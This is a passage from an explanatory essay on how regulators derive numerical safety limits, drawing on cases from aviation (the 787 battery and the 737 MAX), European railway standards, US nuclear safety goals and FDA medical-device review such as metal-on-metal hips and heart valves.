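The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that a short circuit inside one cell started the Boston fire and that the heat spread to the neighboring cells. Boeing had considered internal short circuits, but it assumed from its tests that the damage would stay within one cell, so its calculation left out heat spreading between cells.

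Making the limit ten times stricter would have done little good. Boeing might have added another safeguard against overcharging, the danger it took most seriously, and calculated a lower rate, but a fire in one cell could have spread to the others just as easily. The remedy was a different design, with more insulation between cells and a steel enclosure that vented smoke outside the aircraft. When a cell failed on another 787 in January 2014, the damage stayed within that cell.

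The FAA now advises that when a system is too new for engineers to validate their assumptions, they should build extra caution into the analysis or the design and then collect data in service. This advice fits the 787 well, because its designers could have protected the aircraft against a battery fire without first agreeing on how likely one was.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, a new version of a much older airliner, had software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On October 29, 2018, a false reading activated it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. On March 10, 2019, a false reading activated it on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people.

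In a 2019 report on the assumptions behind the safety assessment, the NTSB found that Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major". A major condition is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 hours, and the ban on single failures that lead to catastrophe does not apply to it. A fleet of 350 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would be allowed about ten such failures annually. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the same fleet would have been allowed about one every thousand years, and a design that depended on a single sensor would have been unacceptable however low its calculated failure rate.

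The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognize the unwanted movement and begin to correct it within about four seconds. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the tail but not the false sensor reading behind it. In the accidents, that reading also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays disagree. According to a 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and called the result catastrophic.

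Boeing's analysis had in effect assumed that pilots would always respond correctly to the fault. Three airline crews faced it in service. The first, flying the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before its crash, had a third pilot in the cockpit and landed safely. The other two did not manage a correct response in time and crashed.

After the first crash, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if nobody corrected the design. The agency let the aircraft keep flying, with a warning to pilots, while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came about three months after that analysis.

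The limit for catastrophic failures was therefore never tested. Boeing applied a limit meant for a much milder failure because it overestimated the pilots. The difficulty remains because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew errors. Manufacturers may count on a pilot's action in a safety assessment if evaluation shows that it needs no exceptional skill or strength and does not jeopardize other safety tasks. A yes-or-no judgment about pilots can therefore change the limit for a failure by a factor of 10,000. Under a 2020 law, the FAA's circular now puts more emphasis on documenting failure modes and the time pilots take to respond to them.

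### What six decades of accidents say about the limit

The overall accident record is a better test of whether the limit itself was too loose. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) counts three fatal accidents in 35.2 million flights by Western-built and some other large jets in 2025, or 0.09 per million. It leaves out the June crash of a Boeing 787 that killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including that crash raises the rate to 0.11.

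Both figures are close to the airliner rate in the air taxi example, 5 × 10⁻⁸ fatal accidents per hour, which is a twentieth of the rate the British regulators started from. Dividing this rate as they did would give a limit of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, or one in 20 billion hours, for each catastrophic condition. The FAA has kept the existing limit because it considers the safety achieved in service still acceptable.

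Traffic has grown about twentyfold since 1965, when jets made 1.8 million flights. If every airliner had 100 catastrophic conditions and each occurred exactly as often as the limit allows, systems would have caused one accident every three years at 1965 traffic levels and would cause about seven a year now, more than the total from all causes in 2025. Real aircraft systems are therefore much safer than the limit requires. The ban on catastrophic single failures is probably a large part of the reason, since it forces designers to add backups even where they could meet the numerical limit without them.

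The fall in accidents is only weak evidence that regulators picked the right number. Airbus divides jets into four generations and averages their fatal accident rates over ten years:

| Generation | First in service | Main advance | Latest ten-year average, fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early jets with basic autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
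| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computerized controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

The averages for the first two generations date from when those aircraft were last flying in large numbers, so part of the difference reflects better training, airports and air traffic control. Much of the improvement also came in accidents that the one-in-a-billion limit hardly affects. New systems saved more lives by preventing human mistakes than a limit on their own failures could have. Between the second and third generations, the rate of crashes in which pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground fell by 87 percent, as navigation displays and terrain warnings spread. Between the third and fourth, the rate of accidents from loss of control in flight fell by 91 percent, and Airbus excludes accidents caused mainly by system failures from that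 category.

In 1992, when the fatal accident rate for large jets had barely changed for more than 15 years, Howard saw the weakness of splitting up the problem. Regulators assessed the aircraft, air traffic control, navigation and airline operations separately, and Howard wanted them to set safety targets for the whole system. The original derivation had assigned a tenth of the accidents to aircraft systems and set no limit on the remaining nine tenths.

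A long-run average hides the first years of a new design. Junietz and colleagues describe higher accident rates in those years, which did not show in the overall rate because there were so few of the new aircraft at first. Airbus now starts each generation's curve in its tenth year, which leaves out that early period. It also counts the 737 MAX in the third generation, with aircraft that date from 1980, so the two crashes in the model's first two years are averaged over more than 14 million flights a year. The 787 battery failures are not counted, because they killed nobody and destroyed no aircraft.

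## Taking a share of the background death rate: railways and nuclear power

The one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft started from the aircraft accident record. Railway engineers and American nuclear regulators have also set limits by starting from the rate at which people die anyway and allowing a new system to add only a small fraction to it.

### Three rules in one railway standard

EN 50126 is the European standard for demonstrating that railway equipment is reliable and safe. CENELEC, the European standards body for electrical engineering, began developing it in the 1990s. According to Junietz and colleagues, the standard introduced three principles for accepting a risk: ALARP, GAMAB and MEM. CENELEC's *EN 50126-2:2017*, the second part of the current edition, covers how to derive a system's safety requirements and apportion them.

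ALARP works in EN 50126 as it does in British safety law, but the standard gives no values for ALARP's upper and lower limits, so an engineer has to find them elsewhere, such as in HSE's figures.

GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), limits a new system to the risk of the one already in service. In the formula T = b × a / n, b is the old system's record, and a and n are both 1. Because the limit applies to the system overall, designers can accept more risk in one part if they remove at least as much from another.

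Suppose a city replaces a metro line with a driverless one. On the old line, accidents killed two passengers in 20 years, over 4 billion passenger-kilometers, so the limit for the new line is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per passenger-kilometer. Doors along the platform edge would stop people from falling onto the track, which could offset some new risk from software. However, two deaths are very few to base a limit on. The 95% confidence interval for the old line's true rate runs from about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, a thirtyfold range.

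European Union law has a similar rule, and the European Railway Agency's *Guide for the application of the CSM Regulation* (2009) explains which existing systems qualify for the comparison. The existing system must have proved acceptably safe in use, and its functions, connections to other equipment, operating conditions and surroundings must be similar to those of the new system. It must also still qualify for approval in the country today. Without that last condition, a designer could copy the safety level of a system from the 1960s.

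### From a child's death rate to a limit

MEM, the minimum endogenous mortality rule, starts from the age at which people are least likely to die, which in rich countries is about ten. The 1999 edition of EN 50126 put the yearly death rate of children aged 5 to 15 at 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000. Because people are exposed to several technical systems at once, the standard allows any one of them a twentieth of that rate:

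2 × 10⁻⁴ / 20 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per person-year

That figure rests on death rates from the 1980s. Junietz and colleagues repeated the calculation with the latest German rates and got a limit of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which implies a minimum death rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 20,000. The limit had become four times stricter because fewer children were dying. A railway that exposed its passengers to a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year would be at half the old limit but twice the new one, even if the railway itself had not changed.

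The choice of age matters far more than the date of the statistics. About 5 percent of 80-year-olds die each year, and a limit set at a twentieth of that rate would be 2.5 × 10⁻³ per year, a thousand times the limit based on ten-year-olds. Starting from the lowest rate protects everybody, because a risk that is small compared with a child's chance of dying is even smaller compared with anyone else's.

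The number 20 is an assumption, much like the 100 catastrophic failure conditions in an airliner. Twenty systems, each running at its limit, would double the risk of death for a child exposed to all of them. Fifty would more than triple it. Nobody keeps a list of the systems, and what counts as one is unclear. A railway could be a single system, or its trains, signals and level crossings could be separate systems, each allowed a twentieth.

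"Endogenous" suggests deaths from causes inside the body, but Junietz and colleagues use the total from the mortality table, which includes accidents. Among Americans aged 5 to 14, the death rate has recently been about 15 per 100,000, and a twentieth of that is 7.5 × 10⁻⁶, three times the German figure. The wider age band explains part of the difference, but more American children also die in road crashes and shootings, so American trains would get a looser limit for reasons unrelated to trains.

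### The European design targets

European law also limits how often individual pieces of railway equipment may fail. Regulation 352/2009 set the first such figure, 10⁻⁹ per operating hour for failures with catastrophic consequences. Regulation 402/2013 replaced it, and an amendment, Regulation 2015/1136, created the present pair of targets:

- If a failure could directly cause an accident that typically affects many people and kills several, it may occur no more than 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour.
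- If it could directly cause an accident that typically affects very few people and kills at least one, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per operating hour.

The *Guide for the application of the CSM design targets (CSM-DT)* (Jovicic, 2017), written for the same agency, gives a derailment as an example of the first kind of accident and a train door opening by mistake as an example of the second. The classification depends on the most credible bad outcome, not the worst imaginable one.

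The targets exist mainly so that countries will accept one another's approvals. If a manufacturer shows that its signaling equipment meets them, another member state can demand a stricter figure only where it needs one to keep its existing level of safety. Instead of using the targets, companies may follow an established code of practice or compare their system with one already in service. The targets apply to electrical and electronic systems, not to purely mechanical parts such as axles.

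The calculation covers only random hardware failures, because CENELEC's standards treat software errors and other design mistakes as impossible to quantify. Besides meeting the target, manufacturers have to control these mistakes through the way they develop and check the system. For a function with the 10⁻⁹ target, they follow the most demanding of four sets of methods, known as safety integrity level 4, and for 10⁻⁷ they follow level 2. The targets don't cover errors by the people who run or maintain the railway.

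When a driver or another system could still prevent the accident, the failure does not lead to it "directly", and engineers can take that protection into account. Braband (2012), in *Rapid Risk Assessment of Technical Systems in Railway Automation*, proposed a scoring method in which each point loosens the limit by the square root of ten, or about 3.2. A familiar, well-practiced action by the driver earns four points, and good working conditions and a reasonable workload earn one each. Six points loosen the limit a thousandfold, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶. An improvised response under stress and in bad conditions earns nothing. Braband considers this kind of scoring generally conservative, but the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots Boeing also expected to perform a familiar action, shows how much can depend on such a judgment.

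If one function failed at the design target of 10⁻⁹ per hour and each failure killed the passenger, a commuter who spends 500 hours a year on trains would face a yearly risk of death of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Five such functions would use up the modern MEM limit of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, while the old limit allowed 20. Most passengers survive most accidents, so the number of functions actually allowed is higher, but meeting the target for each function does not by itself keep a train within MEM.

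Two of Europe's deadliest train crashes since the first target took effect had causes that the failure targets do not address, because the railways had never installed the relevant safety equipment or had left it out of service. In July 2013 a train entered a curve near Santiago de Compostela in Spain at more than twice the speed limit, and about 80 people died. The equipment that could have braked it automatically did not cover the curve. In February 2023 a Greek stationmaster sent a passenger train onto a track where a freight train was approaching, and 57 people died. The line had no working remote signaling. The agency has since begun preparing a review of its safety methods, which Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) describe in *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*.

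### Whether the figure came from aviation

Aviation is the likely model for the railway targets, although the agency does not say so in its guides. Jovicic writes that the targets match the current safety levels of European railways and that these are "similar to the corresponding safety levels of civil aviation". Braband also compares the first target with the aviation criterion for accidents that destroy an aircraft.

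The best evidence is that the railway targets repeat aviation's limits for catastrophic and hazardous failure conditions, and apply them to two kinds of failure described in nearly the same way. The agency had also looked at other industries. *Who applies risk acceptance principles*, a 2013 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, cites an agency report that found harmonized criteria of this kind only in aviation, nuclear power and shipping.

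The rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour may also have reached European law through earlier railway standards, whatever its original source. EN 50129, a CENELEC standard from 2003, already paired that rate with its top safety integrity level. *A Harmonised Risk Acceptance Criterion for Technical Systems in European Railways* (Braband, 2007) defended the criterion after the manufacturers' association had agreed to it, using technical, economic and legal arguments and arguments from existing standards.

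In aviation, 10⁻⁹ is a hundredth of an overall allowance for aircraft systems, which regulators based on accident rates. The railways may have borrowed the number, but their targets are not shares of an overall allowance. Jovicic explains that railways are too complex and varied for an overall criterion covering everything that contributes to safety. Without one, each safety-critical function added to a train raises the permitted risk. In 2015 the European Commission renamed the figures from "risk acceptance criteria" to "harmonised design targets", which describes them better.

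Aviation and railway engineers also count hours differently. Aviation engineers divide the chance of a failure during a flight of average length by the flight's duration, so the hour is an hour of flying. According to Jovicic, the railway "operating hour" relates to the function that fails, and engineers count the time the technical system itself operates.

A limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour can give quite different levels of protection, depending on which hours are counted and how many vehicles each hour covers. For a system that works for only three minutes of a two-hour flight, aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour allows 2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per flight, or 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation. The railway definition, which counts operating hours, would be 40 times stricter. Trackside equipment, however, runs all day and serves many trains. At a junction with 30 trains an hour, 10⁻⁹ per operating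 hour means one dangerous failure for every 30 billion trains that pass, whereas an hour of flight covers one aircraft.

### One tenth of one percent

American nuclear regulators set the acceptable risk from a whole power plant as a share of the background death rate. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission urged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to state more clearly how safe reactors had to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, covers the work from the first proposals onward.

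Early proposals were simply maximum accident frequencies. In 1973 the staff of the NRC's predecessor proposed that serious accidents occur less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts, proposed the same figure for an accident with consequences like those of a mid-sized jet crash.

By 1980 the committee was comparing reactors with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, a little more than a large reactor generates in a year. For the same amount of electricity, it proposed an upper limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths from nuclear accidents, the low end of its estimate for coal, and a goal of fewer than two. To discourage very large accidents, it also raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths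 in one accident counted as about 4,000.

Starr, whose 1969 paper had compared reactors with conventional power stations, now proposed an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person-year, about the risk that people accept in daily life. His design target was 10⁻⁸, a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. The target is 10,000 times stricter than the upper bound, although both are based on risks that people already live with.

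The NRC published a draft policy in 1982, tried out a revised version from 1983 and adopted the final one in August 1986. It has two goals in words. Living near a nuclear plant should bring no significant additional risk to anyone's life or health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of competing ways to generate electricity, without adding significantly to other risks. Two numerical objectives show whether a plant meets them:

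- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

The NRC has used an accidental death rate of about 5 in 10,000 a year and a cancer death rate of about 2 in 1,000. Its objectives, set at a thousandth of each rate, are therefore 5 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶ per person-year. Their sum is 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, which happens to equal the modern MEM figure, a twentieth of the death rate for ten-year-olds in Germany. Because a thousandth of one background rate can equal a twentieth of another, it is hard to judge how strict a rule is from the fraction alone.

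The 0.1 percent figure was a judgment. The NRC considered it low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern about living there, and added that a risk above it would not necessarily be significant. The size of the circle was also a judgment. The 1983 version averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles, so including many distant people at low risk could mask a high risk close to the plant. The final policy reduced the distance to 10 miles, which cut the area by a factor of 25.

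A limit set as a share of the accident rate can also move in the opposite direction from MEM. The rate of deaths classed as accidental in the United States rose from about 40 per 100,000 people in 1986 to about 66 in 2023, largely because of drug overdoses. If the NRC recalculated the first objective from the 2023 rate, it would allow reactors about two thirds more risk than in 1986. Overdoses are a poor reason to relax a limit on reactors, so a regulator who uses this method needs to decide which deaths to include in the background rate and when to update it.

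Both objectives count only deaths. The advisory committee had considered limits on the loss of farmland or water supplies but proposed none. The 2011 Fukushima accident was one of the worst nuclear accidents in history, but a count of prompt radiation deaths would miss its harm. Radiation killed nobody promptly, while more than 150,000 people left their homes, and the prefecture attributes over 2,000 deaths to the strain of evacuation and displacement.

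### Core damage as a working substitute

To check a plant against the health objectives, analysts must estimate how often an accident would damage the core, how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it and how many people it would harm. Each step adds uncertainty. Estimating core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the nuclear fuel, requires only the first step.

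The usual goal is less than one such accident in 10,000 reactor-years, or 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry group, proposed it in 1981. The group based it on the number of reactors it expected, not on the background death rate, so that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island would happen only once in several decades across all of them. At that limit, 100 reactors would average one accident a century, and 400, roughly the number now operating worldwide, would average one every 25 years.

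Two further assumptions connect the core-damage figure of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year to the health objectives. In 1987 the advisory committee recommended that no more than one core-damage accident in ten should lead to a large release of radioactive material, which would limit large releases to at most 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. If each release killed the average person within a mile with a probability of 1 in 20, that person's risk would be at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year, which is exactly the prompt-death objective. But the committee also endorsed a guideline of 10⁻⁶ for large releases, ten times stricter than the limit implied by its other two figures.

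The 1982 and 1983 versions of the policy included the core-damage figure, but the NRC left it out of the final 1986 statement, promising instead to pursue reasonable assurance that no severe core-damage accident would occur at an American plant. In 1990 the NRC called such subsidiary objectives useful for decisions but saw no need to put them in the policy. In 1996 the advisory committee tried to get the core-damage figure made a fundamental goal (NRC, 1998). When the NRC later approved changes to the policy, it refused to make even a general statement about preventing severe core damage a fundamental goal. It also told its staff to specify that the safety goals are "goals" and not limits.

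A plant that misses the goals therefore breaks no rule, but the NRC says the policy shaped the guidelines for deciding whether existing plants must make safety improvements.

### The accident record

Core-damage accidents are rare, but the world's power reactors have now operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, enough for a rough test. Five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The rate depends on what one counts:

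| What is counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severely damaged reactors, worldwide | 5 | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Separate accidents, worldwide | 3 | 20,000 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Separate accidents since Chernobyl | 1 | 16,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Severely damaged reactors, United States | 1 | 5,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

A looser definition of core damage gives a higher rate. In the 1960s and in 1980, some fuel melted at Fermi 1 near Detroit, at Lucens in Switzerland and twice at Saint-Laurent in France. Including these four cases brings the total to nine reactor accidents, or 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year.

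The record is compatible with the goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. At that rate, 20,000 reactor-years would produce two accidents on average, and the chance of three or more is about one in three. The record fits analysts' predictions less well. Studies of American plants have typically estimated a few core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. If the worldwide rate were 3 in 100,000, the average would be 0.6 accidents, and the chance of three or more would be about 2 percent.

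The nuclear industry usually objects that these reactors do not belong in one group. The Chernobyl reactor could surge in power when its cooling water boiled, and it lacked the containment building that Western plants have. Few plants face a tsunami like the one that struck Fukushima. After Three Mile Island, American operators changed their training, instruments and procedures. The industry therefore argues that the pooled rate, which mixes old designs and exceptional sites, is a poor guide to the risk at a modern plant in Ohio.

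But every accident looks exceptional once investigators have explained it. If analysts exclude Chernobyl for its design, Fukushima for its location and Three Mile Island for its age, they are left with thousands of reactor-years and no accidents, and they would get that result however dangerous reactors were. The accidents also exposed weaknesses in how analysts make predictions. At Fukushima, one flood disabled the backup power of several reactors at once. It is wrong to multiply the failure rates of separate parts when a common cause like this can disable them together.

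The three Fukushima meltdowns count as three events against a goal stated per reactor, but they are closer to one event when judging how surprising the record is, because the same tsunami caused all three.

Counting only U.S. reactors avoids most of the objections but leaves too little evidence to estimate the accident rate precisely. One accident in 5,000 reactor-years is consistent with any true rate from about 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻³, a range that includes both the goal and the typical predictions. The pooled record is therefore reasonable evidence that the industry as a whole has predicted too few accidents, but it cannot be used to determine the rate for a particular plant.

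The NRC's history, published in August 2025, still presents the two objectives of 1986 as the measure of whether a plant meets the safety goals. The agency's July 2026 proposal to abandon "as low as reasonably achievable" concerns radiation doses and would not change the wording of the goals. The 1982 draft of the goals applied that phrase to the risk to society, but the NRC deleted the phrase a year later.

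## Holding a new product to its predecessors' record: medical devices

Medical-device regulators can usually find a closer comparison than the background death rate, because most new devices resemble ones that doctors have used for years. For most products, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks only whether the new device is equivalent to an older one, and nobody states an acceptable rate of harm. For a few, including heart valves, it pools the complication rates of earlier products and requires the new product's rates to stay within a fixed multiple of them.

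### Equivalence without a number

The equivalence route is called 510(k), after a section of American law. A manufacturer picks an earlier device, known as the predicate, and shows that its own is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must leave the new device as safe and effective as the old one without raising a different kind of safety question. According to Shapiro's defense of the system, *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (2014), about 98 percent of the devices that need review before sale take this route. Most of the rest need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show that the device itself is safe and effective.

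In the formula T = b × a / n, the 510(k) route sets b to the predicate's record and a to 1, but the manufacturer never has to state a value for b. FDA's *Evidence Models for the Least Burdensome Means to Market* (1999) explains that the vast majority of 510(k) devices reach patients based on a design description and laboratory or animal tests, with no new clinical data.

Holding a new device to its predecessors' record can work well when laboratory tests predict what happens in patients. In the 1980s, the FDA wanted clinical studies of the metal tubes that hold open a bile duct blocked by cancer. Over the first ten submissions, the laboratory results matched the clinical ones, so the agency stopped routinely asking for clinical studies. By 1999 it had cleared more than 40 such submissions.

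Small losses can accumulate, however. FDA explains that a manufacturer may use any legally marketed device as a predicate, including one that itself came through 510(k). If each device is 5 percent worse than its predicate, a difference that no bench test would reveal, the tenth generation is 63 percent worse than the original. Unlike European railway rules, 510(k) does not require that the old system still qualify for approval today. In 2023, FDA drafted four best practices for choosing a predicate, such as avoiding devices with design-related recalls, but did not propose to change the legal standard.

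### Metal-on-metal hips

Most artificial hips have a plastic lining between the ball and the socket. In the 1990s, surgeons adopted designs with a large metal ball in a metal socket, which promised less wear and fewer dislocations. These devices entered the American market through 510(k). More than 500,000 Americans received one (Rising, Reynolds and Sedrakyan, 2012, *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*). In some patients, the metal surfaces shed cobalt and chromium particles that inflamed and destroyed the tissue around the joint.

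The most notorious was the Articular Surface Replacement (ASR), made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. DePuy sold it as a resurfacing system, which caps the patient's own thigh bone, and as a total hip replacement. The FDA cleared only the total replacement. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the implant's predicates, and their predicates in turn, and found 95 different devices or parts. They also point out that many predicates in the 510(k) system had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that surgeons had abandoned some because of poor results. So b is unknown for some parts of such a chain and bad for others.

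Better predicates might not have revealed the ASR's particular weakness. Its socket was shallower than those of rival designs, so if the surgeon set it at a slightly wrong angle, the ball pressed on the rim and wore it down. Rival hips made of the same materials for the same purpose tolerated that error better.

National joint registries found the problem by counting revisions, operations to replace part or all of an implant. In the Australian registry, surgeons had revised 10.9 percent of ASR resurfacings within five years, compared with 4 percent of other resurfacings, according to figures in *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*. For the ASR total replacement, the five-year figure was 9.3 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for other conventional hips. Rising and colleagues cite a failure rate of nearly 50 percent at six years for one type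 of metal-on-metal hip.

The 95% confidence interval for the ASR resurfacing figure ran from 8.7 to 13.6 percent, so even its lower end was more than twice the rate for other resurfacings. A rule that allowed up to twice the old rate would have ruled out the device, but only once the five-year results were available. *Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the introduction of the ASR to 2003, the first Australian reports of high revision rates to 2007 and the first British ones to 2009. DePuy recalled the implant in 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one.

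In 2016, the FDA began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips. Rita Redberg, senior author on the ancestry study, had told UCSF (2013) that premarket approval does not always involve a randomized trial and that high-risk devices should have one.

### The British benchmark for revisions

Britain already had a benchmark for artificial hips when the ASR appeared. In 2000 the National Institute for Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments, told hospitals to prefer hips with a revision rate of 10 percent or less at ten years. NICE applied the same benchmark to metal-on-metal resurfacing in 2002.

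A new design has no ten-year record, so NICE also accepted hips with at least three years of results consistent with the benchmark. If revisions occur at a steady rate, that means about 3 percent revised by the third year. Three-year results can be weak evidence, however. If surgeons have revised 6 of 200 hips after three years, the design looks on course for 10 percent at ten years, but the 95% confidence interval for the three-year figure runs from about 1 to 6 percent. At a steady rate, that range becomes 4 to 21 percent after ten years.

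The ASR hip resurfacing reached the revision rate allowed at ten years within five years. The benchmark did not keep it out of British hospitals, because NICE advised the NHS on what to buy but did not decide what manufacturers could sell. Hospitals could also use newer hips as part of a study.

In 2014, NICE cut the benchmark from 10 percent to 5 percent at ten years. By then the registry for England and Wales had followed enough patients to show that many established hip implants did much better than 10 percent, so the old figure no longer separated good designs from mediocre ones. NICE could make the cut because the registry kept tracking implants after approval. But the change came 14 years after the first benchmark, and a ten-year result always describes implants that surgeons put in at least a decade earlier.

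### Pooled complication rates for heart valves

The outcomes of artificial heart valves are unusually well documented. The surgeon Albert Starr, who implanted the first successful one in 1960, followed his patients for life, and other centers later published long case series of their own. From 1976, the FDA required a controlled trial comparing each new valve with one already on the market.

At a workshop in June 1993, FDA proposed randomized trials of new valves. The manufacturers' association instead wanted to compare each new valve with rates pooled from earlier valves, and FDA accepted that method in guidance the next year. This history comes from *The Story of OPC* (Grunkemeier 2023), a talk by a statistician who helped work out the size of the studies.

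Each pooled rate is an objective performance criterion (OPC). FDA computed the criteria from ten years of published studies covering about 10,000 patients and 45,000 valve-years (a valve-year is one valve followed for one year). Analysts calculate a rate by dividing the number of complications that occur more than 30 days after surgery by the valve-years of follow-up.

The manufacturer of a new valve must show with 95 percent confidence that the valve's true rate is below twice the criterion, so the adjustment factor a is 2. The factor came from a proposal that described its own criteria as "arbitrary". Some margin is unavoidable because a trial cannot reliably show that a valve with an average rate is better than average.

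The margin and the pooled rate together determine how large the study must be. FDA's figure of 800 valve-years comes from a criterion of 1.2 percent a year:

1. An average valve would cause 0.012 × 800 = 9.6 complications.
2. A valve at the limit of 2.4 percent would cause 19.2.
3. Suppose a valve passes if it causes 12 or fewer. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, a valve at the limit would pass about 6 percent of the time and an average valve about 83 percent.

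The designers aimed for 5 and 80 percent, and the actual figures are as close as whole numbers of complications allow. A valve with a complication rate 50 percent above average would still pass about a third of the time. Lowering the factor from 2 to 1.5 would let fewer such valves pass, but the study would need about 2,700 valve-years.

The Avalus, a valve that Medtronic makes from cow tissue, went through this test. The rates below, in percent per valve-year, come from FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2017), and the criteria are half the limits printed there:

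| Complication | Criterion | Limit | Avalus | Upper 95% bound for Avalus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clots that travel to other organs | 2.5 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.55 |
| Clots on the valve | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| All bleeding | 1.4 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.81 |
| Major bleeding | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.55 |
| All leaks around the valve | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| Major leaks around the valve | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Infection of the valve | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 2.11 |

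The upper bounds of zero are an artifact of the formula, since no finite study can rule out every clot. An exact calculation for the study's 834 valve-years gives an upper bound of 0.36 percent, just under the limit of 0.4 percent. A single clot would have raised the bound to 0.57 percent, and the valve would have failed. Even a valve with exactly the average clotting rate has only about a one-in-five chance of getting through 834 valve-years without a clot, so passing this part of the test depends mostly on luck. Similarly, in *Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis*, a study of another tissue valve, one clot put aortic valves above the recommended rate.

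### When the old patients were different

The Avalus valve missed both bleeding limits by a wide margin, but FDA approved it. The agency reasoned that all the bleeding involved anti-clotting drugs and did not suggest a problem with the valve itself.

The trial's investigators, Klautz, Kappetein and colleagues (2017), explained the bleeding rate more fully in *Safety, effectiveness and haemodynamic performance of a new stented aortic valve bioprosthesis*. About two thirds of the patients were already taking blood thinners for other reasons. Of the 15 late bleeds in the first analysis, 11 occurred within six months of surgery, when many patients take extra blood thinners. Counting events per valve-year assumes a constant risk, so a study with mostly short follow-up exaggerates the long-term bleeding rate.

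The explanation is plausible, but Medtronic paid for the trial, which had no control group. If half the patients had received an older valve, the investigators could have seen whether those patients bled just as often. FDA's later analysis had about twice as much follow-up, yet the bleeding rate had fallen only from 3.7 to 3.6 percent a year. This is a weak test because only 100 patients had reached their two-year visit. According to Innolitics' *Edwards Pericardial Mitral Bioprosthesis, Model 11000M*, FDA also approved an Edwards mitral valve whose bleeding rates exceeded the criterion, again on the ground that the device was not responsible, and the criterion does little to protect patients if regulators repeatedly set it aside.

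The opposite error is harder to notice because the device passes. Suppose the pooled infection rate of 1.2 percent comes mostly from frail patients, and the same old valves would infect only 0.6 percent of today's healthier patients each year. A new valve that doubles their risk would match the criterion exactly and probably pass. The formal limit of 2.4 percent would allow four times the risk of the old valves. Data from older surgical practice can have the same effect. If surgeons now stitch valves in more securely, leaks should become rarer with any valve, and an unchanged criterion can let a poor design pass.

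In 1999, the FDA advised manufacturers to look for differences in patients, standard of care, surgeons' skill and methods of collecting data, and to ask whether they could quantify the effects of those differences. Manufacturers can match patients individually with a registry or adjust the criterion for the patients' condition. If neither is possible, the FDA suggested that a trial with its own control group might be less work in the end.

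A large enough benefit can outweigh such differences. FDA approved the first implantable defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, by comparing the survival of at least 100 recipients with that of similar patients in the past. Nearly ten years later, a randomized trial of about 1,000 patients confirmed the benefit. The manufacturers' association cited this case in arguing for fewer randomized trials, but most new valves improve on the old ones by much less.

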